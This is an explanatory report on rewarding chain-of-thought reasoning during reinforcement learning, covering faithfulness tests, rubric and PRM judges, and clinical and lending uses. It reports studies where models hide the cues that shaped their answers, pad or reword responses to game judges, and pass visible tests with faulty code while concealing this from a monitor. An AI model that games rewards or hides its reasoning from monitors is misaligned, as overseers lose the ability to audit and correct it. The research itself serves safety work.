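A developer can look for plausible but unfaithful reasoning by asking a model the same question several times and hinting at a different answer each time. If the model cites the same fact to support different answers, that fact probably didn't determine any of them.

GPT-4o's low score for the honest response is partly reasonable, since abandoning one's analysis because a professor disagrees is poor reasoning. But a judge can only penalise this reasoning in responses that include it.

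The experiment is indirect evidence about training, because Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of the reward models that companies use and did not train a model on its scores. Pan and colleagues describe the result as a preference of models fine-tuned with such rewards, which goes beyond what the experiment tested. Some of the prompts told the model not to be biased by the cue, which gave GPT-4o a reason to give lower scores to responses that admitted the cue's influence. However, GPT-4o still preferred the unfaithful responses when the cue was the professor's opinion, where the prompt included no such instruction.

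Developers can run a version of this test on their own judge before training. They can take correct responses to cases like the embolism one, add a sentence that cites the referring doctor's opinion as a reason, and score both versions. If the added sentence lowers the score, training will probably discourage the model from writing it. A warning sign during training is that the model acknowledges hints less often, even though they change its answers as often as before.

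### When the two rewards conflict

A reward for reasoning conflicts with a reward for answers when information helps the model answer correctly but the model is penalized for mentioning it. Suppose the model diagnoses 70 percent of cases correctly without the referring doctor's opinion and 80 percent with it, and the judge deducts 0.05 whenever the chain of thought gives the opinion as a reason.

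| What the model does | Average reward for the answer | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the opinion | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Uses it and says so | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Uses it without saying so | 0.80 | 0 | **0.80** |

Using the opinion without disclosing it earns the most. Raising the deduction to 0.20 would make disclosed use earn less than ignoring the opinion, but undisclosed use would still earn 0.80.

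Even a small deduction can have a large effect under GRPO when every answer to a case is correct. If four of eight correct rollouts mention the opinion, and the developer adds the two rewards before normalising, those four each get an advantage of −1 and the other four get +1. A small, separately normalised process term, as in FaithMed, weakens the incentive to leave the opinion out but doesn't reverse it.

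Yan and Hewitt cite a 2026 study by Kaufmann and colleagues as evidence that chains of thought can become obfuscated when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. Some rewards for reasoning don't create this conflict. A reward for writing out a dose calculation can help the model get the dose right, and a reward for writing in English has little to do with what influenced the diagnosis.

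Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, created two such conflicts with Llama-3.1-8B. In one, the model answered algebra questions whose prompts included the solution and an instruction not to use it. In the other, it chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that named an occupation, after being instructed not to rely on stereotypes. A reward model ranked ten responses to each question, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer the highest-ranked response to the lowest-ranked.

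To test whether the forbidden cue had influenced an answer, they asked the question again without the cue. They counted a response as unfaithful if its chain of thought didn't acknowledge using the cue and the model gave the cued answer only when the cue was present. The table shows the share of unfaithful responses with the larger of two reward models.

| Training | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
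| Before preference training | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Reward model reads only the prompt and response | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Reward model also learns when the cue produced the answer | 23.6% | 12.3% |

Ordinary training made the pronoun explanations clearly less faithful, but the change in algebra was small. With the smaller reward model, the figures hardly moved from their starting values on either task (25.7 and 13.2 percent). The harm from this kind of training therefore depends on the reward model and the task.

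The last row shows the effect of a simple remedy. When the cue had produced the answer, the researchers added a sentence saying so to the response before the reward model scored it. The reward model could then penalise hidden use of the cue as well as open use. In the embolism calculation, silent use would lose its advantage, and ignoring the opinion would score best with any deduction above 0.10.

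This remedy may teach the model to stop using the cue rather than to disclose it. That is appropriate when the cue is a forbidden solution or a stereotype, but not when it is useful evidence, as a referring doctor's opinion can be. The developer also has to know which cue to remove, which is difficult when a hospital record contains many that could influence the model.

### Padding, confident wording and empty steps

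A policy can also score well with a judge without hiding any particular influence, for example by padding its response with whatever earns credit on the checklist. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini applying a rubric to each response. Before training, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about 10 percent of the criteria, according to the majority verdict of three stronger models. Among the criteria that GPT-4o mini newly judged the policy to satisfy, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent as training went on.

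The most common mistake was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. In the embolism case, a criterion might require the model to explain both that a clear X-ray makes pneumonia less likely and that it doesn't confirm a clot. A judge that accepts the first part alone would let the model omit the warning about the clot.

A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the share of wrongly credited new criteria between 15 and 21 percent, but it couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. Even with this judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise.

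*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for a medical model that wrote four times as much after training. Without the rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of comparisons, and another preferred it in nearly all of them. But both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, so rubric training doesn't always have this effect.

Both studies scored whole responses, but a judge that applies a checklist to each step creates a similar incentive to pad. Padding makes the reasoning unfaithful when the model gives reasons that played no part in its answer. If a chain of thought lists twelve reasons to suspect an embolism, a doctor can check whether each is true but can't tell which ones influenced the model's answer.

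The training reward keeps rising even as responses become padded, so it can't be used to detect padding. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family both grade the same responses, once every 20 training steps. Warning signs include a widening gap between their scores and a growing share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met.

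Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in the prompt, then compare how likely it is to write those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In training with the weaker judge, they stopped converging partway through, within 100 steps of the point where scores from the stronger models peaked. The training judge's scores kept rising until near the end. The check measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

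Judges may also reward confident or fluent wording. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on competition maths using only a PRM's scores. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. On separate problems, the original model's average score was 0.246 and the trained model's 0.641. When the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472. The wording therefore accounted for

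$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

of the gain. The figure is rough because the researchers don't report the effect of rewording the original model's solutions, which might also have lost some of their score. Separately, they searched for strings of text that raised the PRM's scores on flawed solutions and found many connecting words such as "therefore" and "thus".

Before training, rewording ordinary solutions had hardly changed the scores that two larger PRMs gave them. A developer who ran only that test might conclude that wording didn't matter. Repeating the test on the policy's own responses during training is safer.

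With another PRM, which identified the first wrong step, the model learned to write only that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so it earned a perfect score, and accuracy fell to zero. An outcome reward would probably have discouraged such an extreme response. But a model that gets the answer right anyway could still replace specific clinical claims with vague ones, because a judge can't find errors in claims that the model leaves out.

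### Reasoning scored by accident

A developer who decides not to reward the reasoning may still do so by mistake. Anthropic reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward code in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, which involved computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward came from preference models, whose scores the reasoning could affect. It would not have affected rewards from code that only checked the result.

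The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. On one test of whether a model can carry out a secret task unnoticed, the success rate for responses with long reasoning rose from about 0 percent for earlier models to 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Nobody can say whether the error contributed to that increase, because there is no version of Mythos Preview trained without the error to compare against.

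Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading the exact input to the reward function in 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the error. If 8 percent of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing them all. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, so a sample of that size would have at most a 1 percent chance of including an affected episode. For rarer errors, Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought in many episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

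Preventing the reward code from reading a model's reasoning may not remove all the pressure on that reasoning. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, and a chain of such training goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A medical model fine-tuned from an existing one could inherit similar habits even if its developer never scores the reasoning steps.

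### Whether to reward the reasoning at all

The case for leaving the reasoning unrewarded is that it can then serve as evidence about the model. If the model isn't penalised for admitting the referring doctor's influence, training is less likely to teach it to hide that influence, and a hospital that reads the chain of thought might learn how often the model defers. Guan and colleagues note that reading the chain of thought has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour in current reasoning models, but warn that different training procedures could undermine it. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, warn that penalising bad thoughts can hide them without removing the behaviour, and that the change may be hard to detect.

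The loss may also be hard to reverse, since later models can learn from the affected reasoning. Redwood Research suspects that training on the chain of thought mainly changes what a model tends to write when it doesn't need to, rather than its ability to solve hard problems without writing. If so, the model would first stop writing optional remarks that a hospital would need, such as "the referring doctor also suspects an embolism".

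Supporters of process rewards can reply that unrewarded reasoning may be wrong even when the answer is right, as Uesato and colleagues found in school mathematics. The reasoning may also have little effect on the answer, since Yu and colleagues found that outcome rewards often reduced that effect. If a model invents a past clot in its reasoning, a doctor who reads it may act on it, so a developer has a strong reason to penalise such inventions.

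Reasoning can also become uninformative when it isn't rewarded. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, rewards that depended only on the output still produced misleading chains of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen, even when the reward favours safe outputs. A model that learns to make its output look safe may do the same with its reasoning, and safe-looking reasoning gets reinforced if it makes safe-looking outputs more likely.

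A possible compromise is to leave the chain of thought unrewarded and apply the process reward to a separate explanation written for the doctor. Training could then make that explanation more valid and better grounded, while the chain of thought remained available for audits. But Redwood Research points out that models don't always keep their private reasoning distinct from their output, so habits from the explanation could spread to the chain of thought. The doctor would also need to know that the explanation justifies the answer but may not describe how the model reached it.

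Existing evidence doesn't settle whether reasoning should be left unrewarded. In Chua and Evans's study, DeepSeek-R1, which learned mostly from answer-based rewards, acknowledged a professor's opinion in 59 percent of the cases where that opinion changed its answer. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, did so in 7 percent. The gap fits the case for leaving reasoning unrewarded, but the models differ in more than their rewards. A version of Llama that had only imitated R1's responses acknowledged the opinion 48 percent of the time, while the ordinary version almost never did, so a model can also learn to do this without reinforcement learning. According to Pan and colleagues, studies of outcome-based training have found that faithfulness improves at first and then levels off well short of complete disclosure.

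Ferreira and colleagues compared models before and after training, but they chose tasks in which admitting the influence meant admitting to breaking an instruction. A typical medical rubric might not penalise a mention of the referring doctor. A fairer test would be to train copies of one model on the same cases, some with an outcome reward alone and some with a process reward added, and repeat each training setup with several random seeds. Doctors would check the steps for errors, and hint tests would measure disclosure. If the process reward reduced errors without reducing disclosure, the main objection to it would be much weaker. If disclosure fell even though the rubric never penalised it, developers would have good reason not to reward or penalise any reasoning they intend to use for audits.

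## Rewarding faithfulness directly

Leaving the chain of thought unrewarded avoids teaching a model to disguise its reasoning, but it also gives the model no incentive to use that reasoning or be open about it. In 2026, several groups tried to reward both directly. A judge that only reads the text can't do this, because two models that write the same reasoning earn the same score even if only one of them uses it. Most groups therefore based their rewards on behaviour, such as the answer a model gives when its reasoning is stopped early, or the answer another model reaches from the same text. Some of the rewards improved the measures their designers chose, but none of the experiments shows that a medical, legal or financial model became more faithful.

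### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

Yu and colleagues first measured the effect of an outcome reward alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a grid of numbers. Causal importance (CIR), which measures how far the answer's probability moves as the chain of thought proceeds, fell on 19 of the 40. Sufficiency, which measures whether a verifier reaches the same answer with and without the question, fell on 17.

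The model probably didn't need to reason about many of these puzzles. Yu and colleagues trained other copies to answer directly. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies did about 5 points better on average than the copies that reasoned first. On the rest, the copies that reasoned first did 18 points better. An outcome reward gives a model no incentive to preserve text that the answer doesn't depend on. In one extreme case, a small Llama model learning a number puzzle ended up writing only the placeholder from its instructions, "reasoning process here", which would have satisfied a format reward.

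The decline did not extend to hard competition maths, where accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

Yu and colleagues then added one of the two measures to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta \, \mathrm{CIR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \, \mathrm{SR}$$

SR measures sufficiency, and reward weights of 1 worked best. To save computation, CIR was estimated from ten cuts rather than one after every token. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. Three more runs with the CIR reward, at a weight of 0.8, gave similar accuracy. The SR runs were not repeated because of the cost of calling the verifier.

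The rise in the unrewarded measure matters because CIR alone is easy to exploit. The table applies the CIR reward to the four example chains used earlier to explain the measure, assuming that they all reach the right answer and form one GRPO group.

| Chain of thought | CIR | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer settled before the first step | 0 | 1.00 | −1.20 |
| Probability climbs step by step | 0.17 | 1.17 | +0.16 |
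| The same, plus five steps of double-checking | 0.09 | 1.09 | −0.48 |
| Filler until the last sentence gives the answer | 0.34 | 1.34 | +1.52 |

The reward favours filler most and discourages double-checking, but training doesn't seem to have produced filler in the experiments. A verifier can't follow filler, so sufficiency would have fallen. A separate check by a language model also found more concrete steps and calculations after training, though less varied wording.

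A chain of thought can also score well on sufficiency by copying out the question, because the verifier then has the same information in both conditions and will usually give the same answer. Yu and colleagues therefore built a stricter version that removes any restatement of the question before the verifier reads the reasoning. Scores on this version rose too, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain. The stricter check would be harder to use in medicine, because a good chain of thought about the embolism case has to repeat the surgery and the swollen calf from the record, and a filter for restatements might delete that evidence.

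Training on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning also helped. Yu and colleagues chose eight puzzles on which both measures had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write out solutions. They trained the model to imitate the reasoning in those solutions, without the final answers, and then used an ordinary outcome reward.

| Worked examples | CIR at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
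|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose from about 30 percent without examples to between 50 and 63 percent with the larger sets. Sixty-four worked cases is few enough for doctors or lawyers to write, so a developer could try this before building a more complicated reward.

Neither method teaches a model to disclose what influenced it. The reasoning in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment left out the role of the patient's sex, yet it could still have a high CIR.

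### A bonus that had no measurable effect

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested a similar reward on a different kind of decision. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13 percent of the time. A clinical assistant that must decide whether to raise an alert faces much the same choice. The reward was

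$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times (1 + 0.3 \, d)$$

where d is 1 if the decision after the full chain of thought differs from the decision after a shortened one, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision therefore earns 1.3 if the rest of the reasoning changed it and 1 if it didn't. A wrong decision earns nothing.

The bonus had no measurable effect on the quality of the decisions or on how much they depended on the content of the reasoning. Mendi and Bent's control experiment suggests this is because a policy can earn the bonus by depending on having some reasoning there, whatever its content. Cutting the original model's reasoning in half changed 27.7 percent of its decisions, and replacing all of the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 percent. Without any reasoning, this model speaks at nearly every opportunity, so disrupting the reasoning in any way pushes it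 towards speaking.

The 12.6-percentage-point difference between the two figures estimates the effect of the content, because it measures how much more often half of the real reasoning preserves the decision than filler does. Mendi and Bent trained three models with each reward and measured this difference again.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
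| With the bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

The bonus run was 18 points higher than the run without the bonus in the second pair but nearly 5 points lower in the third, so a single pair could be misleading. The bonus runs have the higher average, so a small benefit is possible, but all six results are below the model's 12.6 points before training.

The training signal was also weak. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the rollouts earned the same reward, which gave GRPO no signal because it compares rewards within a group. Mendi and Bent later cut that share to about 3 in 16 by using larger groups and more random sampling. The decisions still didn't improve, and Mendi and Bent don't report how much the decisions in that run depended on the reasoning.

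The CIR reward also lacks a filler control, so some of the gain in CIR may reflect the same dependence on having a reasoning section. The rise in sufficiency is the best evidence against that explanation, because a verifier can only use the content of the text. A developer could also build the control into the reward by rewarding the model only when half of the real reasoning preserves the decision and filler doesn't.

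### Reasoning that other models can follow

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, reward a model when other models can pick up its reasoning partway and reach the same answer. Their method, REMUL, cuts the chain of thought after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its lines. Three "listener" models each continue from every cut. If a is the original answer and aᵢⱼ is listener i's answer after cut j, the reward is

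$$R_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}[a_{ij} = a]$$

which runs from 0 to 9. The answer doesn't have to be right.

This reward conflicts with CIR, because the listeners agree most easily when the opening lines reveal the answer, while CIR is highest when the model settles on an answer late. A chain of thought that began with "this is a pulmonary embolism" could score 9 out of 9 with the listeners and close to 0 on CIR. On an easy case, the listeners would also reach the diagnosis from the record alone, so every rollout would score 9 and the policy would learn nothing.

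The researchers trained two 14-billion-parameter models on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested them on four other sets, including logic puzzles and murder mysteries. The table gives average changes for one of them, Qwen3-14B. The hint column shows how often the model cited a hint that changed its answer. The last two columns score, from 0 to 1, how much the answers suffer when the researchers truncate the reasoning or insert mistakes into it. Higher scores mean the answers depend more on the reasoning.

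| Training | Accuracy (points) | Cites the hint (points) | Truncation | Inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | +2.8 | −2.3 | −0.040 | −0.018 |
| Listener reward only | −3.2 | +4.1 | +0.054 | +0.042 |
| Both rewards added | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Listener reward, then correctness separately | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.033 | +0.031 |
| Reward for citing the hint | −4.9 | +12.6 | −0.040 | −0.026 |

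The listener reward made the model more likely to acknowledge hints and more dependent on its reasoning, but somewhat less accurate. The second model, Phi-4, showed the same pattern, as its score on hints rose 3.7 points and its accuracy fell 2.2. The rise in the truncation score suggests that the policy did not simply learn to state its answer early.

Adding a correctness reward left both accuracy and hint citation worse than before training. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two rewards conflict, and their training curves show the correctness reward stagnating. The weights may partly explain this. In their combined reward, a right answer adds 3 points and agreement among the listeners adds as many as 9. A wrong answer that every listener reproduces therefore scores higher, at 9, than a right answer reproduced five times out of nine, which scores 8. In the CIR reward, by contrast,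 a right answer adds 1 point and the measure adds at most 1, usually much less.

They solved this by training for correctness in a separate stage. After reinforcement learning with the listener reward, they trained the model to imitate the right answers, calculating the error only on the answer tokens. This recovered the accuracy and kept more than half of the gain on hints.

These gains are small and may rest on only a few answers. The hint score counts only questions on which the hint changed the answer, and the smallest test set has 120 questions. If the hint changed 40 of those answers, a gain of 5 points would amount to two answers. The score also comes from a search for telltale words. In Young's tests, this method and a language-model judge ranked models quite differently. The results don't include a range across repeated training runs, although similar changes in two models make chance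 a less likely explanation.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on questions from one of the test sets, a collection of logic problems, its accuracy on that set reached 83.0 percent, compared with 77.3 percent after the general training. But it cited hints 61.3 percent of the time, down from 63.0 percent before any training. A developer who trains a model only on medical questions may likewise make it more accurate without making it more open about what influenced its answers.

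### Requiring the reasoning to match the answer

A simpler approach is to withhold the reward when the reasoning and the answer disagree. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, did this with vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images. Their reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{reasoning and answer agree}]$$

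and a language model judges the agreement. The paper calls this "faithfulness", but acknowledges that it is weaker than a true account of how the model decided. A model that writes "this is a pulmonary embolism" and then gives that diagnosis passes, even if only the referring doctor's note led it there.

With an ordinary outcome reward, accuracy rose during training, but the reasoning contradicted the answer more and more often. Used alone, the combined condition stopped the contradictions from becoming more frequent, but the model relied too heavily on misleading text in the prompt.

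Training broke down when they combined the consistency condition with a measure meant to make the model more robust. In 40 percent of the training prompts, they inserted a caption or an opening line of reasoning, half of them right and half wrong, so that the model would learn to check the text against the image. Instead, it learned to copy the text. When a picture showed carrot sticks but the caption described celery sticks, the model repeated the caption as its entire chain of thought and answered "celery sticks". A model trained with the same captions but without the consistency condition described the picture and answered correctly.

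Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct captions caused copying to be rewarded too often. Requiring the reasoning to agree with the answer could make copying the better strategy. Copying is right half the time and always consistent, so its average reward is 0.5. Suppose that inspecting the image gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, but only 65 percent of those answers come with reasoning that agrees. Under an outcome reward, inspection averages 0.70 and is the better strategy. If the reward also requires consistency, inspection averages only 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455, which is less than copying. A clinical model trained on records that contain another doctor's opinion could similarly learn to copy that opinion.

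### Rewarding information about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows, beyond what the prompt already reveals. They sample n rollouts for each prompt and calculate how likely each output would have been after every chain of thought in the group. If pᵢₖ is the probability that the policy gives to output i after chain k, and output i is Tᵢ tokens long, rollout i earns

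$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i} \ln \frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

If the embolism case has four rollouts and the diagnosis is a single token, two chains of thought might give "embolism" a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.1, for an average of 0.5. A rollout that answers "embolism" after one of the first two chains earns a reward of ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If all four chains give it 0.9, the reward is ln(1) = 0. When a diagnosis is obvious from the record, even a well-reasoned chain of thought adds no information about it.

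The policy could raise this reward by developing a private code in which, for example, "the X-ray is clear" means that the answer will be pneumonia. To prevent this, the method penalises changes in the outputs that follow a given chain of thought, so the words must roughly keep their original meaning. It also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of chains in each group, which focuses training on the least informative ones. It uses no answer key and no feedback from a monitor, so training does not reward the policy for fooling a particular monitor.

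In the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to answer science questions more briefly, which made its reasoning harder to monitor, and then tried to reverse that effect. GPT-5.6 Luna gave each chain of thought two ratings from 0 to 4, one for how easy it was to read and one for how much of the necessary reasoning it included. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

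| Test questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Fourteen academic and professional subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Training for brevity had lowered accuracy, which partly recovered on all three sets. The gains in monitorability are small in absolute terms, since the shortened model's average on the science questions had fallen only from 3.79 to 3.48. A recovery of 56.3 percent would bring it to about 3.66. But another table in the paper gives the recovered model 3.47, slightly below the score before recovery, so the ratings in the two comparisons can't be directly comparable. The figures also come from only two training runs that started from the same shortened model.

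Anwar and colleagues provide stronger evidence from programming. They started with a model that had learned to pass the visible tests with faulty code while hiding this from a monitor. The new training reduced such cheating from 86.3 to 26.6 percent of responses, averaged over five runs. The monitor caught 37.4 percent of the remaining cases, up from 1.4 percent, and wrongly flagged 3.9 percent of honest responses. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught 54.5 percent of cases but wrongly flagged 20.1 percent of honest responses, and far less of the code was correct.

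Most of the cheating disappeared, so the training changed what the model did as well as what it disclosed. That is welcome when the behaviour is cheating, but in medicine a developer would need to check whether the reward had changed any diagnoses.

The evidence that answers came to depend more on the reasoning is weak. On the science questions, the share of responses in which some stretch of reasoning clearly shifted the probability of the final answer rose from 37.4 to 41.9 percent, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. This fits the design of the training, which rewards reasoning that lets a reader predict the answer. A final line such as "so I will answer pulmonary embolism" does that without revealing why the model chose the answer.

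### Training on the test

Hint tests measure disclosure, so a developer might reward a model for passing them. Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B for citing the hint (last row of the REMUL table), and it did so 12.6 points more often, three times the gain from the listener reward. But its accuracy fell by 4.9 points, and it became less sensitive to truncation and to inserted mistakes. Phi-4 cited the hint 9.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

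The model may have learned a habit of mentioning hints without becoming more open about other influences. Anyone looking only at the hint score would have chosen it as the most faithful model in the study. Similarly, a reward for mentioning the referring doctor could produce a sentence such as "I have considered the referral" in every response, whether or not the referral mattered. The hint score can't detect this habit because it leaves out cases where the hint had no effect. A developer could look for it by counting how often the model claims an influence that isn't supported by a comparison of rates like the one in the thyroid experiment.

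Once a measure becomes part of the reward, a rise in it is no longer good evidence of faithfulness. The developer needs at least one other test that works differently and plays no part in training or in choosing which version of the model to keep. The listener reward did fairly well by this standard, because scores on the hint and inserted-mistake tests both rose even though the reward uses neither hints nor inserted mistakes. The measure that Yu and colleagues did not reward served as a partial check. Anwar and colleagues graded monitorability with judges that took no part in the reward. The consistency results of Zhao and colleagues are harder to trust, because the reward and the test used the same question and judges from the same family of models.

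### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that a ranking of the five rewards would mean little.

| Study | Trained model | Task | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 1.5B and 3B | Puzzles | Mostly one, three more for the CIR reward |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | Two of 14B | General reasoning and logic | No spread given |
| Mendi and Bent | 8B | When to speak | Three per reward |
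| Zhao and colleagues | 7B | Questions about images | Varied greatly between seeds |
| Anwar and colleagues | 7B to 120B | Science, code, safety, customer support | Two for science, five for code |

Whether the task requires reasoning probably matters most. Sivakumaran and colleagues chose training questions on which a chain of thought reliably helps. In the image study, suppressing the reasoning of five existing models usually changed their accuracy by less than 3 points, so a reward had little dependence on reasoning to strengthen. Medical exam questions look more like the image tasks, since Xu and colleagues found that reasoning hardly changed accuracy on them. Rewarding a model for making its answers depend on its reasoning could then make it worse, by teaching it to hold back a diagnosis it had already recognised. Long dose calculations would be more suitable for trying such a reward.

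The number of possible answers also matters. When a puzzle's answer is a grid of numbers, the probability the model gives that answer can rise gradually as it reasons. Mendi and Bent found that a measure based on probabilities was useless for their decision, because the model gave its choice a probability near 1 with or without the reasoning. The same might happen with a decision to approve or refuse a loan.

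Model size can't explain the pattern, because both the null result and the collapse came from models larger than those Yu and colleagues trained successfully. Differences in controls and the number of runs explain more of it. Mendi and Bent used the strictest control for content, ran each reward three times, and found no effect. Zhao and colleagues warn that the random seed sometimes mattered more than the choice of training data. Differences of a few points in the other studies might shrink with similar controls and repeated runs.

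### The nearest medical experiment

None of the five studies trained a model on clinical, legal or financial work. MMLU-Pro includes health and law questions, but Anwar and colleagues used it only for testing and pooled the results across subjects.

MedAgent-R1, by Chen and colleagues, comes closest. It searches guidelines and research abstracts, lists the evidence with citations, and then answers. Its reward withholds all credit for a correct answer unless the cited source supports every claim:

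$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{every claim supported}] + \text{smaller terms}$$

The smaller terms reward relevant searches and well-supported claims, and penalise extra searches. Without that penalty, the policy could retrieve many documents and cite several for each claim to raise the chance that one supports it.

| Training | Accuracy | Claims uncited or not supported by their citation |
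|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good examples | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then an outcome reward | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then the gated reward instead | 75.1% | 4.7% |

The accuracy figures are averages over three runs. A small model that checks whether one text supports another gave the rewards, and GPT-5.5 graded the claims afterwards, so the evidence of improvement doesn't come only from the training judge. This is strong evidence that a gate can improve groundedness without lowering accuracy, and that an outcome reward alone can make groundedness worse.

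Chen and colleagues believe that the outcome-only model answered from memory and added citations afterwards. The gated model could be doing the same with better citations, because the reward checks only whether the sources support the claims. FaithMed, by Zhang and colleagues, also leaves open whether the model answers from memory first. A developer could test for this by replacing the retrieved guideline with one that recommends a different drug. If the model still recommends the original drug without mentioning the conflict or giving a reason for setting the guideline aside, the citations don't show how it reached its answer.

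## Deciding whether the reasoning can be relied on in medicine, law and lending

An organisation that accepts a trained model must also decide how its staff may use the model's written reasoning. A doctor might use it to check a diagnosis, a lawyer to find the authorities behind an argument, and a lender to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. The doctor and the lawyer mainly need valid, grounded steps, which they can compare with the patient's record or the case law. The lender needs to know what actually led to the refusal, which only faithful reasoning can show. The legal rules on explanations differ in much the same way.

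### Reasoning that a doctor can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions isn't a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a version issued about three weeks earlier, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance isn't binding. Hospitals may still use software that fails a criterion, but FDA can regulate it as a device.

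Under the fourth criterion, the developer must intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement. FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software. It also recommends that the output for each patient include the relevant findings and identify missing data. One of FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match a named practice guideline, and indicates whether the record is missing any expected information.

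Grounded reasoning can meet most of these recommendations. A doctor who can see the swollen calf in the record and read the guideline can judge the model's recommendation, however the model reached it. FDA adds that it helps to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. When a conventional program matches findings to guideline criteria, the logic it displays is the logic that produced the output. A language model can write out the same matching after choosing its answer for another reason, and FDA's recommendations under this criterion don't include testing whether this happened.

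FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. A model that has learned to pad its reasoning to satisfy a rubric would conflict with that advice. In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A suspected embolism is an emergency, so a tool designed for cases like the running example would probably be a device, however good its reasoning.

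### Reasons that a lender must give

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious, such as the age of a car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

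The reasons a lender gives for a refusal need to have led to it, so groundedness is not enough, because a reason can be in the file without having affected the decision. The explanation doesn't need to be fully faithful, since the lender can leave out minor influences and the order in which the model considered the factors.

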